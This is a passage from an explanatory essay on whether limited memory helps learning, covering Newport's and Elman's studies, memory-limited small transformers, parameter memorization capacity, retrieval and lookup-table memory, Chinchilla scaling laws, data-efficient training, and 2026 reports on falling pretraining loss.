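Children usually end up speaking a language better than people who start as adults, although adults can hold more in mind. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children succeed partly because they take in less, an idea known as "less is more". Newport had studied deaf people who learned American Sign Language at different ages. Many of its signs combine smaller meaningful parts. People who had signed from birth used these parts correctly, while late learners often treated a sign as a single unit.

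A simplified calculation shows how a small memory might help. Suppose a sign has three parts and its meaning also has three. Three parts can be taken singly or in combination in seven ways, so a learner who takes in the whole sign and the whole meaning has 7 × 7 = 49 possible links between them. A child who catches only one part of each at a time has 3 × 3 = 9 possible links, and the correct ones are among them.

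*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews some later experiments that fit this idea. Children tended to make an inconsistent artificial language regular, but adults didn't. Adults learned an artificial language better if they first heard a simplified version. This second result is evidence that simpler lessons help, but only indirect evidence that a smaller memory does.

In 1993, Jeffrey Elman tested whether a network would learn better if it started with simpler input or a shorter memory. The network read invented sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. Some sentences had clauses inside them, as in "boys who chase the dog run", so the network had to remember the subject until it reached the verb. It failed when it got the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when it got simple sentences first. It also succeeded with the full mixture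 when Elman wiped its memory every three or four words at first and then gradually lengthened the interval.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) tried to repeat this and got the opposite result. Their networks learned best when given complex sentences from the start, especially when the language was more realistic, with limits on which nouns could go with which verbs. They suggested that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture partly because its initial connections were too weak. They also pointed out that such a network starts small on its own, because it learns links between neighbouring words first and can use more distant words only after it has learned what is worth remembering.

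### Small language models with human-like memories

Researchers have recently returned to this question using transformers, the networks behind today's language models. To predict a word, a transformer gives every earlier word a score and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much each word contributes. Normally it can use a word from many pages back as easily as the previous word. Experimenters can therefore test the effect of a memory limit by adding one and keeping everything else the same.

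Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, gave a small model a memory that grew during training. They subtracted a penalty from each word's score that increased with its distance, so that

weight ∝ exp(score − m × distance).

The penalty rate m started at 1 and shrank by 40 percent with each pass through the training text. At first, a word ten places back had about 1/22,000 of the weight, relative to the current word, that it would have had without the penalty. After ten passes, it had about 94 percent of that weight.

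The model trained on five million words of speech to children aged one to six. It was then tested on how often it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model with the growing memory scored 62.2 percent, against 56.5 percent for an unlimited model and 56.8 percent for one with a fixed limit. When the researchers reversed the schedule so that memory shrank, the model scored 56.5 percent.

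Two other teams kept the limit fixed throughout training. Madhyastha and Adamcova (2026), in *Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity*, got their best results with a window of five tokens. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, used a memory that held the last ten tokens perfectly and faded for older ones.

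| Study | Memory limit | Words of training text | Gain in grammar score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and colleagues | Growing memory | 5 million | 5.7 |
| Madhyastha and Adamcova | Window of five tokens | 10 million | 6.7 |
| Madhyastha and Adamcova | Window of five tokens | 100 million | 1.2 |
| Thamma and Heilbron | Fading memory | 10 million | 1.0 |
| Thamma and Heilbron | Fading memory | 100 million | 2.3 |

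The most likely reason for these gains is that most grammatical links in a sentence are between words that are close together. An unlimited model has to learn this from data, while a limited one has it built in. Such a built-in assumption, called a prior, should help less as training data increases, which is what Madhyastha and Adamcova found. Thamma and Heilbron also expect the benefit to shrink in models that train on billions of words, but in their experiments it grew as the training data increased from 10 million to 100 million words.

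The limits also made some results worse. With a growing memory, the score on sentences that leave out a repeated word, such as "Mark fixed one worn canal, and Roger fixed more", fell from 73.3 to 43.1 percent. To understand "more", a model needs the first half of the sentence. With 100 million words of training, a five-token window lowered the score on such sentences from 78.1 to 69.2 percent, and a seven-token window lowered the overall score. When Thamma and Heilbron let memory fade from the first token, the model got worse at predicting text and made many spelling mistakes. They added the ten-token buffer only after seeing this.

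The results also depend on the details of each method. Bu and colleagues tested a growing memory like Mita and colleagues' on different training text and found no improvement in grammar. Another kind of growing memory, in which the model learns how much to forget based on the words that come in between, did help.

These limits resemble human memory only loosely. The five-token window applies to each layer of the network separately, and each layer extends the model's reach by four tokens, so information can travel up to 48 tokens through a twelve-layer model. If the limits made models more human, the models should also get better at predicting which words slow people down when they read. Madhyastha and Adamcova found that predictions improved when the models had little training data, Thamma and Heilbron found that predictions got worse, and Bu and colleagues found no reliable improvement.

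Children's advantage in learning languages could also have an explanation other than growing memory. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* that ordinary language models don't get worse at learning a second language when they start it later. Experience with a first language is therefore not enough to make a later one harder to learn. But according to Mita and colleagues, the same team produced a similar effect by making the connections that mattered most for the first language harder to change. Adults may have trouble with new languages because their brains protect what they already know from interference, which would have nothing to do with the size of their memories.

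At larger scales, models do very well without these limits. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that large language models now predict text much better than people do, partly because they retain earlier words almost perfectly. Human readers lose track of sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" is closer to the verb. One would expect such mistakes if a memory limit does more harm than good once a person knows the language.

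### Adapting to a limit

Griffiths traces particular human abilities to limits on time, computation and communication. Because time is short, people need strong priors that let them learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not live long enough to see them. Limited computation leads people to break problems into parts, and limited communication leads them to rely on language, teaching and writing.

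The Rubik's cube illustrates the effect of limited computation. A computer with enough memory can look up a solution that never takes more than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need around 50, but people can learn, remember and teach their methods, which fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

So these abilities are ways of coping with limits, and their existence doesn't show that the limits are good. Griffiths doesn't claim that it does. He writes that a system with enough computation doesn't need intermediate goals, and that machines that can copy data directly may never need anything like teaching. A walking stick helps a person with a bad leg, but she would still be better off with a good leg.

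Some memory limits may exist because memory is hard to learn to use, rather than because they are adaptations. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) describe computational models in which working memory is small because it is hard to learn which item belongs in which role and when to replace it. A brain that worked this way might have twice as many places to store items and still use only a few of them well. A student would then gain little from extra capacity until she had learned to manage it.

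The timing of lifting a limit might also matter. An adult who got a much larger memory would keep the habits she had formed without it, such as looking for patterns and splitting problems into parts, and could also use the extra room. A child who had never needed those habits might not develop them. The small models with growing memories offer some support for this idea, but only for grammar and only with little data.

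## What have machines gained from more memory?

Experimenters can also give a language model more memory in several ways. A model's parameters hold what it learned in training, much as long-term memory holds what a person has learned. Its context window is the text it can read at once, and some models can also search an outside store of information. Experimenters can expand each of these without changing the others.

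### How much a parameter can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each token had 2,048 equally likely values and so carried 11 bits of information. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model must have stored the other ten. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits across the whole dataset, then repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

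Storage in a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences of 64 tokens. Across all the models, storage came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Writing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

For a model with a billion parameters, the total is

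1,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes.

That is enough for about 720 million words of English at Shannon's one bit per character, or about 16 years of reading for eight hours a day. It is also more than three times the billion bits that Landauer thought people remember from a lifetime. An adult's knowledge of English, at 12.5 million bits, would fit into 3.5 million parameters. Yet a model that small writes far worse English than an adult, because it also needs parameters for combining words.

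The figure depends on what a model stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about two bits per parameter, which was based on invented facts. It also cites Lu and colleagues (2024), who estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, even if it trained on them 100 times. So having too few parameters can limit how many facts a model stores.

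### Does a full memory force a model to generalize?

When Morris and colleagues switched from random tokens to real text, the models first memorized individual passages. Their predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training text approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. One theory Morris and colleagues offer is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common.

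Today's models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens.

This looks like good evidence that a limited memory helps a learner to abstract, but more text alone might also help a model generalize, because it provides more evidence about the patterns in language. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train models of different sizes on the same data.

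Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained models to divide numbers on a clock face. On a clock with seven hours, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 past a full turn of seven. A model can memorize a table of such answers or learn the rule behind them. On a clock with 113 hours, the answers to half of all possible division problems contain about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye's models could store about 0.8 bits per parameter, so a model needed roughly 55,000 parameters to memorize those answers.

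Many models with more than enough memory to store the answers learned the rule without memorizing the answers first, which suggests that a full memory isn't what forces a model to find the rule. Only considerably larger models memorized first and learned the rule later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

Song and Ye explain this as a race. In their experiments, the number of passes through the data that a model needed to memorize random answers was about

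12 × exp(11.1 × f),

where f is the share of its capacity that the answers would fill. A model that the data would half fill needed about 3,100 passes, and one that they would fill by a tenth needed only 37. Learning the rule also got quicker in larger models, but not by as much. So the larger models memorized first mainly because memorizing had become so easy, and they still found the rule in the end. These were tiny models with one very regular task, but they show that spare memory need not prevent abstraction.

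Memorizing may even be part of learning well. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on artificial languages. They counted a sentence as memorized only if the model predicted it better than it could have by learning the language from the other sentences. Every model had memorized some training sentences by the time it was best at predicting new ones. With more training data, models learned the language better and memorized less by this measure. They also tended to learn better when training temporarily skipped sentences they had already learned well.

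### Taking memorized material out

Knowledge and reasoning are partly separate inside a model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of parameters that hardly affect a model's predictions on average but may matter a lot for a few passages. They removed these combinations from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested what it could still do.

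| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding answers in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model lost rare facts first. Its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78 percent, while its accuracy on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, hardly fell.

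The loss in mathematics shows where the separation between memory and reasoning fails. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model set out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The logic tests supply nearly everything a solver needs, so they don't show how well a model reasons when it has to use its own knowledge. Similarly, someone with perfect logic couldn't answer the crushed-ice question without remembering the rule about surfaces.

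To find out how much a model gains from having more memory, somebody has to add some.

### Searching a library

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, an early large test of giving a language model more memory. Larger models are better partly because they compute more and partly because they memorize more, and the researchers wanted to increase memory without much extra computing. RETRO divides its text into pieces of 64 tokens. For each piece, it searches a store of nearly two trillion tokens for similar passages, then uses those passages and the text that followed them to predict the next piece.

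On a standard collection of texts, RETRO predicted about as well as GPT-3, then a leading model, with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. The two models were trained differently, so a fairer comparison is with similar models that couldn't search. In that comparison, search improved predictions about as much as having ten times more parameters. The gain stayed constant from the smallest model tested to the largest. RETRO's predictions also improved when the researchers enlarged the store after training, a way of adding knowledge that takes little computing. The predictions got worse once RETRO retrieved more than about 40 passages at a time, perhaps because the later ones were less relevant.

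However, better prediction does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Some of RETRO's gain came from copying passages that overlapped with the test data, although Borgeaud and colleagues found that it also predicted better where there was little to copy.

### A lookup table inside the model

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning directly in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary models waste computation working out things they could look up. In their example, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers of processing, it still represents "Wales" as a country. By the fourth layer it represents the word as a royal title, and only in the sixth as Diana herself.

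The team, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, built a memory called Engram to let the model skip these steps. The model uses the last two or three tokens as an address in a huge table and fetches the entry stored there. A gate then compares the entry with the rest of the text and reduces the entry's influence if the two don't fit.

The baseline was a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion parameters, a model with many subnetworks that uses only a few of them for each token. In a second model, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts. Both models had the same total size, used the same amount of computing per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion parameters and was otherwise identical to the second.

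| Test | No table | Table of 5.7 billion | Table of 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts of varying obscurity (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
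| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Adding a lookup table raised the score on reasoning puzzles by five points and the score on trivia by only about two, although one would expect a table to help mostly with facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that with the table, the early layers don't have to recognize names and stock phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. In support, they found that the output of the fifth layer in the model with the table most resembles the output of around the twelfth layer in the baseline.

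They also switched the table off in the finished model. The model kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. It had never trained without the table, so some of this loss may reflect the sudden change. Still, the table evidently holds much of the model's factual knowledge, while reading comprehension depends mostly on other parts of the model.

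If the explanation is right, the table helps a model in the same way that familiar chunks help a chess master. The evidence is indirect, because a resemblance between layers doesn't show that the model used the extra layers to reason.

The two models with tables differed only in the amount of memory. More than tripling it raised most scores slightly, did not change the score for competition mathematics, and lowered the score for writing programs. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger table was not fully trained, because its advantage was still growing when training ended.

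Memory also couldn't replace computing. In smaller models of a fixed size, Cheng and colleagues varied the share of idle parameters (those not used for a given token) that went to the memory table rather than to experts. The best results came with a share of 20 to 25 percent, and the benefit had disappeared at about 60 percent.

Other teams have had broadly similar results. *Lngram* (2026) compared models of about 2 billion parameters and found that lookup memory improved their overall performance. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports gains on most tests of general ability, reasoning and coding, though the MMLU score fell from 64.8 to 64.0. *NGM* (2026) lists several more models using the same idea, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

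The gains are less reliable in specialized science. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added lookup memory to two existing models. The weaker model's accuracy rose from 46 to 53 percent on questions about laboratory procedures in biology, but fell from 63 to 56 percent on a test of understanding molecules. The fall is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it could be chance. The stronger model did not improve on the procedure questions but got better at ordering the steps of a procedure. Bi and colleagues argue that a stored association helps a model that lacks it, but can distract one that would have reasoned correctly anyway.

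### Finding a fact in a long text and using it

A larger context window lets a model use more text at once. DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, can take in a million tokens, enough for several novels. If holding more information at once were enough to improve reasoning, these models should reason far better than people.

Cheng and colleagues tested their models on texts of about 32,000 tokens. In the easiest task, the model had to find one fact hidden in irrelevant text. In others, it had to find several facts, follow a value passed from one variable to another, answer questions using a collection of documents, or list the most common words.

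| Task | No table (% correct) | Table of 5.7 billion (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | 100 | 99.3 |
| Find several facts | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| Follow a value between variables | 77.0 | 89.0 |
| Answer questions from documents | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| List the most common words | 4.5 | 5.9 |

These are fairly small research models, and the best current systems would do better. But even with the whole text available each time, the same model scored from about 5 to 100 percent depending on the task. Finding one fact only requires matching the words of the question to a sentence, while listing the most common words requires combining evidence from the entire text. Tests of human working memory show a similar difference between holding information and working with it.

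The lookup table is a different kind of memory from the window and holds nothing from the text being read, but it also helped the model make better use of the same window. According to Cheng and colleagues, a model that can look up stock phrases has more capacity left to connect distant parts of a text. The advantage remained when they compared models that had predicted text equally well before training on long inputs.

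### Memory that lasts from one task to the next

Most language models don't learn from the work they do after training. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, keeps a record of its actions in the context window, but its parameters stay the same. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), long tasks go wrong when the record outgrows the window or when the data the model stores about each earlier token fill the processor's memory. A longer window postpones these failures but doesn't make the model more skilled at later tasks.

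One alternative is to store notes as text and search them, much as RETRO searches its library. Another is to let part of the model change as it works. In November 2026, the Chinese company MemTensor released MemT-1.0-Pro with Nvidia. The model has a block of memory that it updates after each turn of a conversation. Yang (2026) reports in *MemTensor and Nvidia launch MemT-1.0-Pro* that learned gates control what the block writes, erases and forgets. A user can save the memory as a file and load it later, so the model can draw on the earlier conversation without rereading it.

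For a history of 128,000 tokens, this memory takes up about 1/66 of the space a conventional model needs to keep the whole history in context. MemT-1.0-Pro ranked first among models with built-in memory on a set of 11 memory tests. It can also store experience from earlier programming tasks and use it in later ones. Yang writes that this improves performance on long programming tasks but doesn't say by how much.

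Some systems that search stored text still do better on very long histories that require many precise details. One would expect this, because a memory of fixed size has less room for each part of a longer history. Text notes keep the details, but the model has to find the right note and work out what it means for the new task. Updating all the parameters would avoid the fixed limit, but new lessons could then damage old knowledge, as they did in the network that learned about penguins.

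The important question for the feedback claim is whether remembering past tasks makes an agent better at new ones. An agent that remembers how it fixed one program saves time when the same fault recurs. To show that it has become more capable in general, researchers would have to test it on unfamiliar problems with and without its accumulated memory, using the same amount of computing each time.

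### Learning speed and the timing of memory

Engram's results also indicate how much memory can speed up learning. The model with the smaller table matched the baseline's final accuracy at predicting text after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, so it needed 8 percent less data. On long documents, it matched the baseline's final performance after 41,000 steps, a saving of 18 percent. The table therefore made learning between 1.09 and 1.22 times as fast. That gain is useful to a developer who pays for the training, but it is smaller than one would expect if poor memory were the main reason learning is slow.

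It may matter when a learner gets extra memory. Cheng and colleagues' models had their table throughout training, so the rest of their processing could develop around it. Bi and colleagues added memory to models that had already been trained without it, and the results were mixed. The studies also differ in their models and tests, so timing may not explain the difference in results. But an adult who received a memory implant would, like Bi and colleagues' models, have already learned without it. Borgeaud and colleagues did get good results by adding search to models that were already trained, but those models first needed a little more training to use it.

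## How do data, model size and compute limit learning in machines?

Cheng and colleagues' lookup table reduced the training data a model needed by 8 percent. Developers have made much larger gains by enlarging the whole model and training it on more text with more compute. They have trained enough models of different sizes to estimate how much model size, data and compute each limit learning.

### How well a model predicts

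Language models do much of their learning in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, when they learn to predict large amounts of data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how developers score these predictions. The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of one in ten gives 2.3.

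The average score over a long text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.69 per token equals one bit, so the loss measures how much information each token still holds for a reader who predicts as well as the model.

### A formula for the loss

The best-known formula for predicting the loss dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the company DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted the results with

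L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers chose to fit their results. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not always guess the next word. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little data. The first shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, and the exponents α and β determine how fast.

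Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a published graph, fitted the formula again and got 0.35 and 0.37. They also found that the original margins of error were far too narrow, because margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

The correction changes what the formula implies about Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

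| Part of Chinchilla's loss | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable text (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Too few parameters (A/N^α) | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Too little data (B/D^β) | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

A lack of data accounted for two-thirds of the loss that DeepMind could still have removed from Chinchilla with more data or a larger model, according to the original fit, but the corrected fit implies that data and model size limited Chinchilla about equally.

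### Dividing a compute budget

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to correct it. Chinchilla therefore took

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens. Compute-optimal training means choosing the split that gives the lowest loss. At that point, one percent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as one percent more data, which in the formula means

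α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used a similar amount of compute, but it was a quarter of the size and was trained on almost five times as much text. It scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on exam questions in many subjects. This result led developers to adopt a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

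The rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards, so companies often train small models for much longer. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. If the corrected constants applied to it, the loss from its small size would be more than five times the loss from limited data, so training it on more text would hardly help.

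### Removing one limit at a time

Suppose a developer wants to halve the part of the loss that comes from limited data. D^β has to double, so D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β). With the original β of 0.28, that is

2^(1/0.28) ≈ 12 times more data.

With the corrected exponent, halving the loss from limited data takes about 6.6 times as much data. Chinchilla would have needed over nine trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, and its total loss would have fallen by only 0.04, or 2 percent. To halve the loss from limited model size as well, DeepMind would have had to make the model 7.3 times as large. Together, the two changes would have taken nearly 50 times as much compute.

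A developer who is short of text might instead try to make up for it with a bigger model. The formula shows how far that can go. In a compute-optimal model, the loss from limited size is β/α times the loss from limited data. Unlimited parameters would remove the first of these entirely. The loss from limited data could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the total was back where it started. The amount of data needed for the same loss would fall by a factor of

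(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original exponents this is about 8.5, and with the corrected ones about 7.1. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a similar figure, Patel's rough estimate of ten. The saving also gets more expensive as the model grows, as these figures from the corrected exponents show:

| Size of model | Data needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 100% | 1 |
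| 2 times larger | 57% | 1.15 |
| 10 times larger | 29% | 2.9 |
| 100 times larger | 19% | 19 |
| Unlimited | 14% | Unlimited |

This is the same pattern as in Amdahl's law. In compute-optimal training, model size and data are already balanced, so if only one is increased, the other soon limits learning.

In *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) review ways to reduce the data, memory and computation that training requires. They conclude that reducing one alone often just makes another the bottleneck. For instance, choosing the most useful training examples saves data, but identifying them can take a lot of processor memory and time. When developers adapt a finished model to a new task, the limit is often processor memory rather than calculation speed.

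### Using compute in place of data

The factor of seven applies when a model grows and the rest of its training stays the same. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token once. A developer with plenty of compute and little text can do better by changing the training method.

The simplest change is to go through the text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* with about 400 training runs. Up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but further passes helped less and less. By their fitted formula, R repeats after the first pass are worth as much as

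15.4 × (1 − exp(−R/15.4))

new texts of the same length. Three repeats are worth 2.7 new texts, fifteen are worth 9.6, and even endless repetition is worth only 15.4.

Repetition helps a model more when the wording changes each time. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. Training on both the original and rewritten pages was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone.

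*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used a much smaller collection of 265 articles and books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. A large model picked out the people, things and ideas in these texts and wrote 455 million tokens of new passages about how they were connected. After training on the new passages, a smaller model answered 56 percent of questions about the books without access to them, up from 39 percent. Training on the original texts alone gave no such gain. A model apparently has trouble using a fact it was trained on in only one wording when a question is worded differently, and the student had the same difficulty with the crushed ice.

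Some of the benefit of rewriting may come from the model that does it, since that model has learned from far more text than the learner. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training the rewriting model on the same limited collection as the learner. The rewriting model learned how related documents differ and then wrote new ones, which still brought a good part of the gain that 20 times as much real text would have brought.

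Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. Going through the text many times with a large model eventually made its predictions worse, because it began to overfit. They found two remedies:

- Stronger regularisation, which means discouraging the model from fitting accidental details. They used a method that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that only patterns with repeated support in the data keep a strong influence. The best setting was 30 times stronger than usual.
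- An ensemble, a group of models trained separately whose predictions are averaged. Each model makes some accidental errors of its own, and these partly cancel out.

They estimated that with enough compute, the combination would match a standard recipe using 5.2 times as much data. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model one-eighth the size could learn from its predictions and keep 83 percent of the benefit.

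The largest reduction in training data so far, tenfold, comes from *NanoGPT Slowrun*, an open contest that the research company Q Labs started in 2026 to get the best predictions from 100 million tokens. By March, an ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted as well as a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 100 million tokens would have only five million parameters. The ensemble had 18 billion, 3,600 times as many.

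Diffusion language models can also get more out of repeated text. Most language models learn to predict the next token, so each pass over a text trains them on the same predictions. A diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, and each pass hides different ones. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that diffusion models kept improving for about 100 passes over the same text, but needed much more compute than ordinary models.

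All of these experiments on scarce data used far less text than the tens of trillions of tokens or more that a leading model trains on. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that their saving would persist with more data, but they did not test it at anything like that scale. The savings also can't simply be multiplied together, because the methods partly overlap in how they help a model learn more from each passage without memorizing it.

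Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, uses compute to produce new data. The model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, a checker marks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes this as making synthetic data, with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. It only works if the model sometimes succeeds. A thousand attempts will produce one success on average if the chance of success is one in a thousand, but almost certainly none if it is one in a billion. Companies therefore pay experts to write examples for the skills they want, and Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

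### The fall in loss in 2026

Companies used to keep secret the loss, or prediction error, of their best models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this error since 2022. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that much of modern AI rests on training a model to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well it predicts.

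OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The news digest overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for its successor, GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, GPT-4 40 percent, and the later model 47 percent.

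Most of the improvement came at the end. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the improvement from GPT-4 to the model that produced the mathematics would have taken nearly seven years.

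A scaling law predicts the opposite. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the loss falls by less each time. Suppose the removable part is 0.20 and compute grows fivefold every year. With the corrected exponents, the loss would fall by 0.050 in the first year, 0.037 in the second and 0.028 in the third. For progress to accelerate suddenly, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, or improved its data or methods.

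It could have done all of these after a long delay. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. If so, part of the acceleration is progress OpenAI would otherwise have made earlier. But the delay probably doesn't explain all of it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over about three and a half years averages about 0.04 a year, still roughly twice the earlier rate.

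Some of the change could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change in tokens came in 2024, so it can't by itself account for a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that recent models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 other models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. That weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because the 19 didn't include any of OpenAI's main models.

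Some evidence from another company suggests that very large training runs aren't essential. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Anthropic also has an unreleased model from November whose loss is well below that of its earlier models.

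OpenAI has not published the compute used for each point on its curve, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the acceleration came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against compute instead of dates.

### What a fitted law can forecast

A scaling law is most reliable when a developer keeps the method and the type of data the same and increases only the model size, the amount of data and the compute. DeepMind chose Chinchilla's size this way, based on experiments with models less than a quarter as large, and the choice turned out well.

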